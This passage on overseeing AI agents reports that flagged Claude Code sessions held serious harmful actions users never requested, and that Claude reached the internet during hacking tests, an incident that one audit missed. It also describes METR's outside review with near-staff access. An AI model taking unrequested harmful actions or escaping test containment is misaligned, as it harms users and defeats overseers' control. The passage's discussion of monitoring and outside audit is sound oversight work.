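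In real use, people have approved agent sessions that contained serious harm. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model regrade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used a classifier instead. These rates don't show how common such harm is, because they cover only flagged sessions, and they don't prove that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode.

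A check can only find problems in the records it covers. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The retailer would make the same mistake if it audited refunds but not the gift cards the agent had issued.

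Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing files for METR, which is modest evidence that outside scrutiny helps. METR had already assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, plus company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish about risk.

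Giving evaluators greater access has already produced a finding less favourable to the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen extensive private data agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers still have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

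These evaluators look for catastrophic risks and won't check the retailer's agent. The retailer can set up a smaller version of the arrangement by giving its outside accountant direct access to the payment system, the agent's logs and the staff's corrections, and asking for a report that the team running the agent can't edit.
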